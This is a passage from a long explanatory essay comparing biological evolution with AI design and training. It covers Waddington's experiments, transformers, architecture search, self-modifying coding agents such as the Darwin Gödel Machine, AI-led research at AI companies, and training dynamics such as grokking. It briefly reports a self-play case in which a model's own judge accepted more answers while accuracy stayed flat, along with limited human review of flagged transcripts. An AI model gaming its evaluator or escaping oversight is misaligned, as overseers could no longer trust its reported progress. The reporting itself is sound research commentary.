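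He then bred two lines, heating the pupae in every generation. In one he bred only from flies with the defect, and in the other only from flies without it. By generation 16, heating produced the defect in 85 per cent of the first line and 7 per cent of the second. By generation 20, the first line had reached 98 per cent, though the second had gone back up to 23 per cent for reasons Waddington couldn't explain. Part of the early rise came from better timing of the heat shock, but that can't account for the difference between the lines.

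In each generation, Waddington also let some pupae from the first line develop without heating. None had the defect until generation 14, when a few did. He bred from such flies and produced four lines in which between 67 and 95 per cent of flies had the defect at a normal temperature. Heating had let him identify the flies that were already closer to developing the defect, without changing their genes.

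*Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes a simple model of how this could work. A fly develops the defect if it makes more than a certain amount of some substance, and heat lowers that threshold. Suppose the amounts follow a bell curve, with the normal threshold 3.5 standard deviations above the average and the heated threshold 0.4 above it. About 34 per cent of flies then have the defect after heating, but only one in 4,000 has it without heating. If selection raises the average by two standard deviations, about 95 per cent have the defect after heating and 7 per cent have it without. Breeders can then stop using heat and select the flies that have the defect anyway, which were almost absent from the original stock.

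Waddington thought his flies already carried most of the relevant variants, because the lines began to diverge at once and his crosses showed that many genes were involved. A 1959 experiment supports him. The geneticist K. G. Bateman repeated the selection with flies that had no genetic variation, and the defect did not become more common. New mutations may still matter in other cases, since some researchers suspect that heat stress causes them. The genetics blog Genes to Genomes describes a more recent experiment in which unusual traits, such as forked bristles, first appeared 4 to 12 generations after heating began. That delay would be surprising if the flies had carried all the necessary variants from the start.

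The defective wing had no known benefit, and Waddington chose it only because he could select for it. The experiment shows that assimilation can happen within a few dozen generations under strong selection, but not how often it happens in the wild. Santos and his colleagues also distinguish assimilation from the Baldwin effect as Baldwin described it. Assimilation can use genetic variants already in the population, whereas Baldwin's idea relied on new ones arising while learning kept the animals alive.

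### How development biases variation

Development also biases the variation available to selection, making some changes to the body common and others rare. The same genes help to build a mammal's left and right legs, so a mutation that lengthens one usually lengthens the other. If each leg needed its own mutation, a lineage could evolve longer legs only by passing through a fitness valley of animals that limped. Shared development lets it cross that valley in one step. It also makes lopsided designs, such as the male fiddler crab with its one huge claw, harder to reach.

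This bias can evolve too, because the links between traits also depend on genes. Suppose a mutation makes a fish's upper and lower jaws grow in proportion. Fish with matching jaws feed better, and this immediate benefit is enough for the mutation to spread. Afterwards, any mutation that lengthens one jaw tends to lengthen both, so more of the later variants are useful.

### Does evolution learn?

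In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, the evolutionary theorists Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that this kind of change is a form of learning. They claim that evolution can gather information from past environments and use it to produce better variants in new ones, and that the mathematics of learning explains how.

The central comparison is between gene networks, in which genes affect one another's activity, and networks of neurons. Let x_i be +1 or −1, depending on which form of trait i the environment favours, and let b_ij be the strength of the link from trait j to trait i during development. If two traits should match, selection favours mutations that make the link between them more positive. If they should differ, it favours mutations that make the link more negative. On average, therefore, the change in the link has the same sign as the product of the two traits:

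```
change in b_ij  ∝  x_i · x_j
```

Neuroscientists know this as Hebb's rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". The activity of two neurons directly changes the connection between them, whereas in evolution links change at random and selection keeps the ones that help. Both processes can build up the same pattern of links.

A small example shows how such a network could generalise. Imagine an insect-like animal with front, middle and hind pairs of legs, in which each leg can be long (+1) or short (−1). Its lineage has lived in four environments. One favoured long legs on all three pairs, and the others favoured long legs only at the front, only in the middle or only at the back. The two legs of a pair should match in all four environments, so the products for that link add up to 4. Any two legs from different pairs should match in two environments and differ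 in the other two, so the products for their link add up to zero.

Development now links the legs within each pair but leaves the pairs independent. Six legs could form 64 patterns of long and short, but this animal's development settles into only eight, in which each pair matches. Four of the eight are patterns that no past environment favoured. If a new environment favours long front and middle legs with short hind ones, a random change to the early embryo has about a one-in-eight chance of producing that pattern, instead of one in 64. But if it favours a long left leg and a short right one in the same pair, the lineage is worse off than it would be without the links.

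An evolving network can also fail to find the general rule. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) distinguish between discovering regularities shared by past environments and finding "quick fixes" that work in the current one. Machine learning systems have the same problem, called overfitting, when they fit their examples so closely that they do badly on new ones. Engineers reduce it by adding noise to the examples or penalising unnecessary connections. Variable environments, or a penalty for each link between genes, might reduce it in evolution too.

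The number of past forms a network can retain is also limited. In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) investigated how this limit depends on the network's size. In the standard neural model that uses Hebb's rule, a network of 1,000 units can store only about 140 random patterns before they interfere with one another.

There is much less evidence from real animals. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* cites an experiment on several species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally produce "supersoldiers", a caste with very large heads. Researchers induced supersoldiers in the laboratory, which suggests that these species had kept the developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. This resembles recalling a stored pattern. But much of the programme may have survived because the ants still need it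 to produce ordinary soldiers. Recalling an old form is also less impressive than generalising, which means producing a useful new one.

Some versions of the claim go well beyond gene networks. *Evolutionary Connectionism* applies the same principles to relationships between species in an ecosystem. In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) extend them, as a hypothesis, to the origin of new kinds of individual, such as the first many-celled organisms. They conclude from the comparison between evolution and learning that evolution is more intelligent than biologists had realised, and they reject the more modest reading that some learning is no cleverer than random variation and selection.

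Two processes can follow the same equation and still differ greatly in how well they work. In the leg example, each environment had an equal and lasting effect on the links. In a real population, a slightly better link may bring such a small advantage that drift overwhelms it, and a long stay in one environment may erase what the lineage gained in earlier ones. The comparison may also need to give more weight to mutation. *Evolution and Learning* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016), a response to Watson and Szathmáry, discusses the mechanisms of mutation, including gene fusion.

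The claim can also become too easy to confirm. *Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016) suggests that when a supposedly difficult trait, such as the eye, turns out to be reachable in small steps, we might credit evolution with finding building blocks that made the problem easy. But the trait would also be reachable in small steps if the problem had always been easy. Conversely, Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that evolution's success suggests that good paths exist, but not that they would exist without learning and development.

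A better test would compare populations with different histories. Some would evolve in a series of environments that share a regularity, such as two traits that must always match, and others in an equally varied series without one. If evolution generalises, the first group should produce useful variants more often and adapt faster than the second in a new environment that keeps the regularity, but not in one that breaks it.

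## Redesign by engineers and by automated search

Even if evolution can learn from past environments, it can reach a new design only through animals that live and breed. Engineers, like the one in the three-digit example, can change several parts at once, and the stages in between don't have to work, because they may exist only as sketches. Engineers can also copy a part from an unrelated machine, whereas a lineage of frogs can't copy the eye of an octopus. And they can foresee some of a change's effects and reject a bad idea before building it.

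### From recurrent networks to transformers

Until about 2017, the best programs for translating text were recurrent neural networks. Such a network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. If x_t is word number t, written as a list of numbers, and h_t is the summary after that word, then

```
h_t = f( W · h_(t−1) + U · x_t )
```

W and U contain the network's weights, and f is a fixed function. Training changes the values in W and U but not the form of the equation. Whatever those values are, the first word can affect the network's response to the fiftieth only if information about it is retained through 49 updates. A summary of 1,000 numbers also stays that size whether the text has ten words or 10,000.

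In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It has no running summary. For each word i, the network works out how relevant every word j is and combines information from all of them:

```
output_i = sum over j of ( a_ij · v_j )
```

Here v_j is the information that word j supplies, and a_ij is larger when word j is more relevant to word i. This mechanism, called attention, can pass information between any two words in one step. Training the old network's weights could not have produced it, because no values of W and U add a direct connection between distant words. A large recurrent network might learn to imitate a transformer's answers on some tasks, but it would still have a different design.

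Vaswani and colleagues removed the running summary and added a signal that marks each word's position. The two changes depend on each other. A recurrent network registers word order because it reads the words in sequence. Without the summary or the position signal, the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so removing the summary alone would have ruined the translations. Adding the signal alone would have helped a recurrent network very little. A lineage that could take only useful steps would have faced a fitness valley here, but the designers could foresee the problem and plan both changes before building anything.

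They also borrowed from image-recognition networks a shortcut that lets information skip a layer. The new network started with random weights, so at first it could not translate anything. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the larger version translated English into German better than any earlier system.

The transformer still built on years of work on recurrent networks and on attention, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Engineers first added attention to recurrent networks, where it was already useful, and only later removed the recurrent part. Redesign can skip steps that evolution can't, but engineers, like evolution, tend to start from something that works.

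### What limits a designer

Designers can only use mechanisms they have thought of. Chappell and Sloman note that scientists and engineers have not yet rediscovered the full variety of information-processing mechanisms that evolution found.

Foresight also depends on understanding the design. Sloman described experimenters who used simulated evolution to produce neural networks for controlling robots. Some of these networks worked but seemed impossible to understand, like old software that people have patched for years. An engineer can still change such a network, but only by trial and error. Sloman thought that better concepts might reveal a higher-level order in designs that look unintelligible in detail. Brains are hard to understand too, and *The Wisdom of Nature* argues that people should hesitate to think they can improve on evolution's work when they don't yet understand it and their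 repairs so often go wrong.

Testing takes time and money too. A 20-layer network with five options for each layer can be designed in 5^20 ways, or about 95 trillion. At an hour each, training and testing them one after another would take about 11 billion years, so designers have to rule out nearly all of them without a test.

### Assembling a brain or growing one

A designer might also know exactly what to build but have no way to build it. Sloman worried that this would be true of assembling an adult human brain instead of growing one.

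By Zador's figures, a list of the targets of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take up about 460 terabytes, which would fit on two dozen large hard drives. The list leaves out the strength of each connection. A machine that placed a million connections a second would need about three years to finish. The completed parts would have to be kept alive during that time, and neurons start to die within minutes without oxygen. Growth avoids both difficulties because billions of cells build at the same time, and blood vessels grow along with them.

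Present methods cannot assemble even much simpler living things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that building a living system from nonliving chemicals is still very difficult, partly because reactions that work alone may fail when other compounds are present. However, nobody has shown that assembly is physically impossible.

Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can load it onto another machine, where it works immediately without having to learn anything. In that sense, ready-made adult minds, or at least ready-made adult designs, are possible in software. But nobody knows how to write the weights of a modern language model by hand, so companies find them by training and then copy them. Finding the design still takes something like growth, even though installing it does not. Copying also doesn't settle Sloman's question about software, because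 that question assumed human-like limits on the hardware.

### Automated search over architectures

Neural architecture search automates part of the designer's work. A program proposes an architecture, trains a network with it, measures the result and uses the score to choose what to try next. Conventional versions search only among options that people have specified, as *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) explains. If those options include five kinds of layer, the search may find an excellent arrangement of them, but it can't add a sixth. A search over recurrent networks would not have found the transformer unless someone had included attention among the options.

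Newer systems loosen this restriction by using language models, which can write an architecture as code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both a starting architecture and the set of variations around it, and a conventional search then explores that set. The EvoTreeNAD system starts with neither an architecture nor a hand-specified search space.

These searches have produced many new designs. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and reported 105 architectures that beat the previous best. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes 1,062 machine-proposed architectures, which the researchers tested by training networks with 14 million to 350 million weights. Those networks are much smaller than today's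 leading models, and an architecture that performs best at that size may lose its advantage in a larger network. The transformer was still the standard design for language models when these results came out.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches over designs for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The search can change an agent's tools, instructions and working methods, but the language model's weights stay fixed. The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead.

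1. An archive stores the agents. It begins with one, which can only run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent may be picked.
3. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and agents that pass this first stage attempt 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest then go on to 200.
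5. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

The last step is a loose test of viability, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce offspring. An agent with a poor score can still become an ancestor of the best one. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

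After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents could view part of a file instead of the whole, make more precise edits, and try a problem several times before choosing an answer.

The researchers also tested two versions of the system, each with one feature removed, and both did worse than the full system. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The second had no archive and always edited its latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder.

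OpenAI has since found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, in an audit released in February 2026. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests, so these flaws probably don't explain most of the gain, but they make the final score of 50 per cent hard to interpret. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, which is better evidence of real improvement.

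A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent's descendants will perform well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Choosing parents this way applies Sloman's distinction between current power and potential.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. They tried the new system on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

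| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. The difference between the hyperagents and the hand-adapted system could be due to chance.

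A further experiment tested the improvement procedure itself. The researchers took procedures that had evolved on the first two tasks and applied them to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each procedure had 50 rounds to improve the same starting agent and stayed fixed throughout. The original procedure produced a median gain of zero, and the evolved ones produced a gain of 0.62.

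This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents. There is less evidence that the gains compound. When the procedures could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The evolved agents seem to have started ahead, and the others mostly caught up. The language model, the tasks and the rules for testing and choosing parents also stayed fixed. The researchers don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

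Few other studies test the improver this directly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. Without such a comparison, the final product might be better only because the system made more attempts. The paper also mentions a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

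### Could a program invent its own languages?

In 1996, Sloman asked whether a program that could write only assembly language (a particular machine's low-level instructions) could extend itself by inventing languages like Lisp or C++, or a new operating system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents write Python, which can express any computation, so they could in principle create a new language. So far they have made more modest additions, such as the hyperagents' memory for lessons from earlier rounds and their tool for tracking scores. Both made later changes easier, as a new language might, but programmers have used such tools for decades.

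The language models in these systems have also learned from vast amounts of human code in many programming languages, so a language they produced might largely recombine existing ones. Sloman's program would have had to start from assembly language alone. His question therefore remains open for that case, even if a present-day agent can write a working compiler on request.

### How much of AI development AI now does

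AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to *AI is now building AI* (Raj), Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

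These are the company's own figures, and its own model helped produce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. As part of supervision, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see only about 50 of them.

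In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

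Writing code faster does not speed up the whole process by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose that writing code takes half the time needed for an improvement and people do the rest. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, then

```
overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8
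```

Even if the writing took no time, the overall speed would only double. For a self-sustaining loop, AI would also have to take over the remaining work, including deciding what to try and judging whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about a system that designs its own successor, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

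*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* predicts that for the foreseeable future, people will still make the major advances that need new ideas or a fundamental redesign. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a reason to doubt that people will stay as involved as they are now. But the index counts tasks, and a company could automate most of them while people still supplied the few ideas that changed the architecture.

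## Training a network by gradient descent

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and changes all of them slightly, over and over, so that the network's answers move closer to the ones in a set of examples. The architecture stays the same throughout.

A neural network is a long formula. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. The loss measures how wrong the final output is. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A network that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

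In gradient descent, the training program works out how much the loss would change if one weight increased slightly while the rest stayed the same. This is the slope for that weight. A method called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights together, and the program then changes every weight at once:

```
new weight = old weight − step size × slope
```

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. It should return its input unchanged, and the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1. The output is ab and the loss is (ab − 1)², so the slopes are 2(ab − 1)b for a and 2(ab − 1)a for b. With a step size of 0.1, training goes like this:

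```
start:        a = 0.50   b = 1.00   output 0.50   loss 0.250
slopes:       −1.0 for a, −0.5 for b
one step:     a = 0.60   b = 1.05   output 0.63   loss 0.137
two steps:    a = 0.68   b = 1.09   output 0.74   loss 0.067
```

Further steps bring the weights to about 0.84 and 1.20, whose product is 1.

Training therefore follows a path through the possible settings of the weights. Every point on the path is a complete network that gives some answer, good or bad, to any input. None of these networks has to survive in a world, so training continues even if the network produces nonsense for the first thousand steps. But each step has to follow a measured slope, so the program can't jump to a much better setting far away. Training also can't change the architecture. Whatever the values of a and b, the small network multiplies its input by a constant, and making it square its input would require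 a redesign.

### Networks that exist but training rarely finds

A function is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it. It is findable if gradient descent is likely to reach such a setting from a standard random initialization, given as much data and time as it needs. Fewer functions can be found with the data and computing power available in practice.

A network may be able to compute a rule that it rarely learns by gradient descent. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, chose 25 weights by hand for a network that applies this rule perfectly. They then trained 64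 networks of the same architecture from random weights, with a million examples each, and only three learned the rule.

Larger networks did better. More than half succeeded with three times as many filters, the small groups of weights that scan the grid. To predict two steps ahead, a network needed about four times the minimum number of filters for the same success rate. For three or more steps, even 24 times the minimum wasn't enough. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports no success with minimal networks at three or more steps. It mentions similar behaviour when simulated evolution adjusts the weights, but gives no figures.

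*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) offers the "lottery ticket hypothesis" as a possible explanation. A large network contains many small subnetworks, and training succeeds if at least one of them starts with suitable weights. A rough calculation supports this. In a network with three times the minimal number of filters, any two of the six first-layer filters can work with any one of the three second-layer filters, which makes 45 combinations. If each had an independent 3/64 chance of success, the same as a minimal network, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for three separate minimal networks. The combinations share filters, so the true chance should be lower, and the observed rate of over 50 per cent is plausible.

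Multiplication is a case closer to language models. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1 per cent accuracy, and a 12-layer network did no better. The same two-layer architecture reached 100 per cent when the training examples first included the intermediate calculations, which the researchers then gradually removed. So suitable weights existed, but ordinary training did not find them.

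The network trained in the ordinary way quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the answer, then one more. It never learned the middle four, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carrying. Adding a second training target, the running sum, solved the problem without any worked examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training got stuck at a local optimum, a setting from which every small change makes the loss worse. A long plateau is not enough to show this, because some networks improve after a very long one. The experiment shows most clearly that training did not find a solution within its budget. The difficulty also depends on the architecture, since *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a very different network with only 321 weights that learned to multiply perfectly.

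### What steers the path

Whether training succeeds can depend on the starting weights. The two-weight network can never learn from a = b = 0, because both slopes are zero there. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a network that had gone on to learn the Game of Life and reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight. About 20 per cent of the altered networks then failed to learn the rule. When they reversed one sign in a network that had already learned the rule and trained it again, about 90 per cent failed. A network can therefore have no downhill path to a perfect solution even when it differs from that solution in only one weight.

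The training data matter too, because they determine the slopes. In the Game of Life experiments, the minimal network succeeded far more often when the boards had a particular proportion of live cells. Training programs usually estimate each slope from a small batch of examples, so a different order of examples gives a slightly different path. But experiments on language models, described below, suggest that the order doesn't always affect which mechanism forms.

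A step size too large for the slope can raise the loss instead of lowering it. In the two-weight example, a step size of 1 instead of 0.1 takes both weights to 1.5, and the loss rises from 0.25 to about 1.6. The next step raises it to about 16.5. The training method can also affect the kind of solution a network reaches. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses random batches, lay in smoother and more accessible regions.

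Training also seems to favour simple solutions, and one likely reason is that more settings of the weights produce them. Suppose each weight can take any value between 0 and 1. One solution needs five weights to lie within 0.01 of particular values, and another needs ten. The first solution then occupies 0.02^5 of the possible settings and the second 0.02^10, so about 300 million times as many settings produce the first.

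Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes this more exact. It uses a number λ, the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby settings work almost equally well. After n examples, an ideal statistical learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

```
n × loss + λ × ln n
```

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. The learner prefers A until it has seen about 43,000 examples, then prefers B. A series of such switches would produce learning in stages, from simple to complex. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this theory as an idealised model of training. Gradient descent follows one path and doesn't compare all possible settings, so the theory doesn't prove that gradient descent prefers the same solutions. A solution with a low λ also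 may not look simple to a person.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

People often picture training as a ball rolling into one of many separate valleys, and the two-weight network has two such valleys. It works perfectly at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but any continuous path between these points passes through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is 1.

With two more weights, c and d, the network's output becomes (ab + cd) times the input. If a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 at the start, c and d can rise to 1 while a and b fall to 0, keeping ab + cd equal to 1 throughout. Then a and b can fall to −1 while c and d return to 0, again keeping the sum at 1. Since the output for a given input never changes along this path, there is no longer a barrier between a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

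Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for such paths between networks that classify small photographs. For each architecture, they trained ten networks from different random starts. The trained networks differed in their mistakes, and in the deeper architectures the sets of images that any two got wrong overlapped by at most 70 per cent. To find a path between two trained networks, they placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between them and moved each downhill at right angles to the chain. Where the loss between neighbours was still too high, they added another network.

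The table gives average results for photographs in ten categories.

| Architecture | Error of trained networks | Highest error on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, one convolutional layer | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| Three convolutional layers | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-56, a deep network | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-100, a deep network | 4.9% | 5.1% |

For DenseNet-100, the highest training loss on the path was 0.0026, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Barriers were lower in deeper and wider networks. Draxler and colleagues attributed this to spare capacity, which lets many other weights adjust to compensate when one changes.

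These results suggest that low-dimensional pictures of valleys are misleading for large networks. A flat point is the bottom of a closed valley only if the loss rises in every direction from it. If each direction had an independent one-in-two chance of curving upward, this would happen with probability 1/4 in two dimensions and about one in a million in twenty. Directions in a real network aren't independent, but with millions of weights there are many more ways around a barrier.

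However, the researchers searched for these paths between networks they had already trained. Nothing drives gradient descent along a flat path, since there is no slope to follow. A path between two good networks also does not show that every bad network has a path to a good one. The minimal Game of Life networks, which have almost no spare capacity, often failed.

### Delayed generalisation

Small steps in the weights can still abruptly change what a network does. One of the best-understood examples is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at them. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits the first report to Power and colleagues in 2022, who saw it in small tasks such as modular addition.

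Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a network can memorise the ones it is trained on without learning anything about the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers eventually solve this task. The network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by rotating. It combines the positions of x and y by a standard identity,

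```
cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx) · cos(wy) − sin(wx) · sin(wy)
```

where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. A total of 113 brings the position back to the start, so the rule for going past 112 needs no separate mechanism.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure its growth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they removed the parts that did the rotation and tested how well the network did by memory alone. They found three phases. First, the network memorised its examples. Then the rotation mechanism grew gradually, while performance on new questions stayed poor. Finally, the memorised answers faded and stopped outweighing the correct ones, so performance on new questions jumped.

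Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. In many experiments, weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, speeds up the change. But *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes grokking without weight decay and says that no unified explanation exists yet. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, any penalty on the weights and the amount of data. It also warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that shortened the delay more than 50-fold by amplifying the slowly changing part of the slopes.

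### Induction heads

Language models show a sudden change early in training. Suppose a text mentions an invented person called Zorbel Finch and later repeats "Zorbel". A model that relies only on which words usually follow others can't predict "Finch", because the name wasn't in its training data. A model with an induction head can, because this component finds an earlier use of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next.

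The mechanism needs two attention heads (units that move information between words) in different layers. One head gives each word information about the word before it. The other uses that information to find the word that followed "Zorbel" last time, and copies it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token (a word or part of one) of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew sharply during a short period early in training, just as induction heads appeared. The overall loss curve showed a visible bump at the same time.

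Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in prediction shifted to match. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text. The evidence that induction heads produce most of this ability in large models was mainly correlational.

It may seem odd that small steps could build a mechanism whose parts are useless alone. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the mechanism has three parts, and its effect on the output is the product of their strengths. The slope for each part is then proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at the same small strength u₀ and grow together, then in suitable units of time

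```
rate of growth of u = u²
u after time t      = 1 / (1/u₀ − t)
```

Starting from 0.01, the parts take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only nine more to reach 1. The mechanism's effect, u³, is a thousandth of its full strength after 90 units and complete after 99. A mechanism can appear suddenly even though its parts have been growing since the start. If two of the three parts began at exactly zero instead of slightly above it, all the slopes would be zero and no part would grow.

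Experiments fit this picture fairly well. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe how a small transformer changes during training. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together formed the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether particular examples trigger the sudden development of induction heads. The most influential examples were spread evenly through training. Influential examples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period of rapid change, and induction heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95 per cent of the examples in that period. The sudden change in this case seems to result from steady accumulation rather than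 from a special batch of data.

### Learning in stages

Other networks go through a series of such changes. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports on small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Their loss on the last word of each sentence fell in clear steps. The networks first used statistics about groups of three neighbouring words and only later learned the grammar's rules.

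In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), a transformer had to predict how potions would change stones according to hidden rules. It first learned which stones could appear in a given puzzle. It then spent many passes through the data doing no better than chance at telling which half of those stones a potion could produce. Soon after it learned this, it learned to pick the exact stone. Some training settings changed the stages or kept the network from reaching the later ones in the time available.

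Stages also occur when a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained a network to find short routes across a grid and measured how far its results fell short of the best possible. The shortfall stayed roughly constant for long periods and dropped fairly quickly between them.

Large models are harder to study, but some developers release versions saved during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that Pythia, a family of language models released for studying training, has 154 saved versions of each model. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used 45 saved versions of another model, OLMo-2, to count its retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant information from earlier text, and found that their number rose abruptly. All 45 versions came from one training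 run, so the abruptness might depend on that run's data or step size.

Some researchers hope to detect such changes by estimating λ during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that the estimates shift at the same points as known changes in transformers. But so far researchers have matched the shifts to these changes only after training, and nobody has used λ to predict a change.

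### Jumps that come from the measurement

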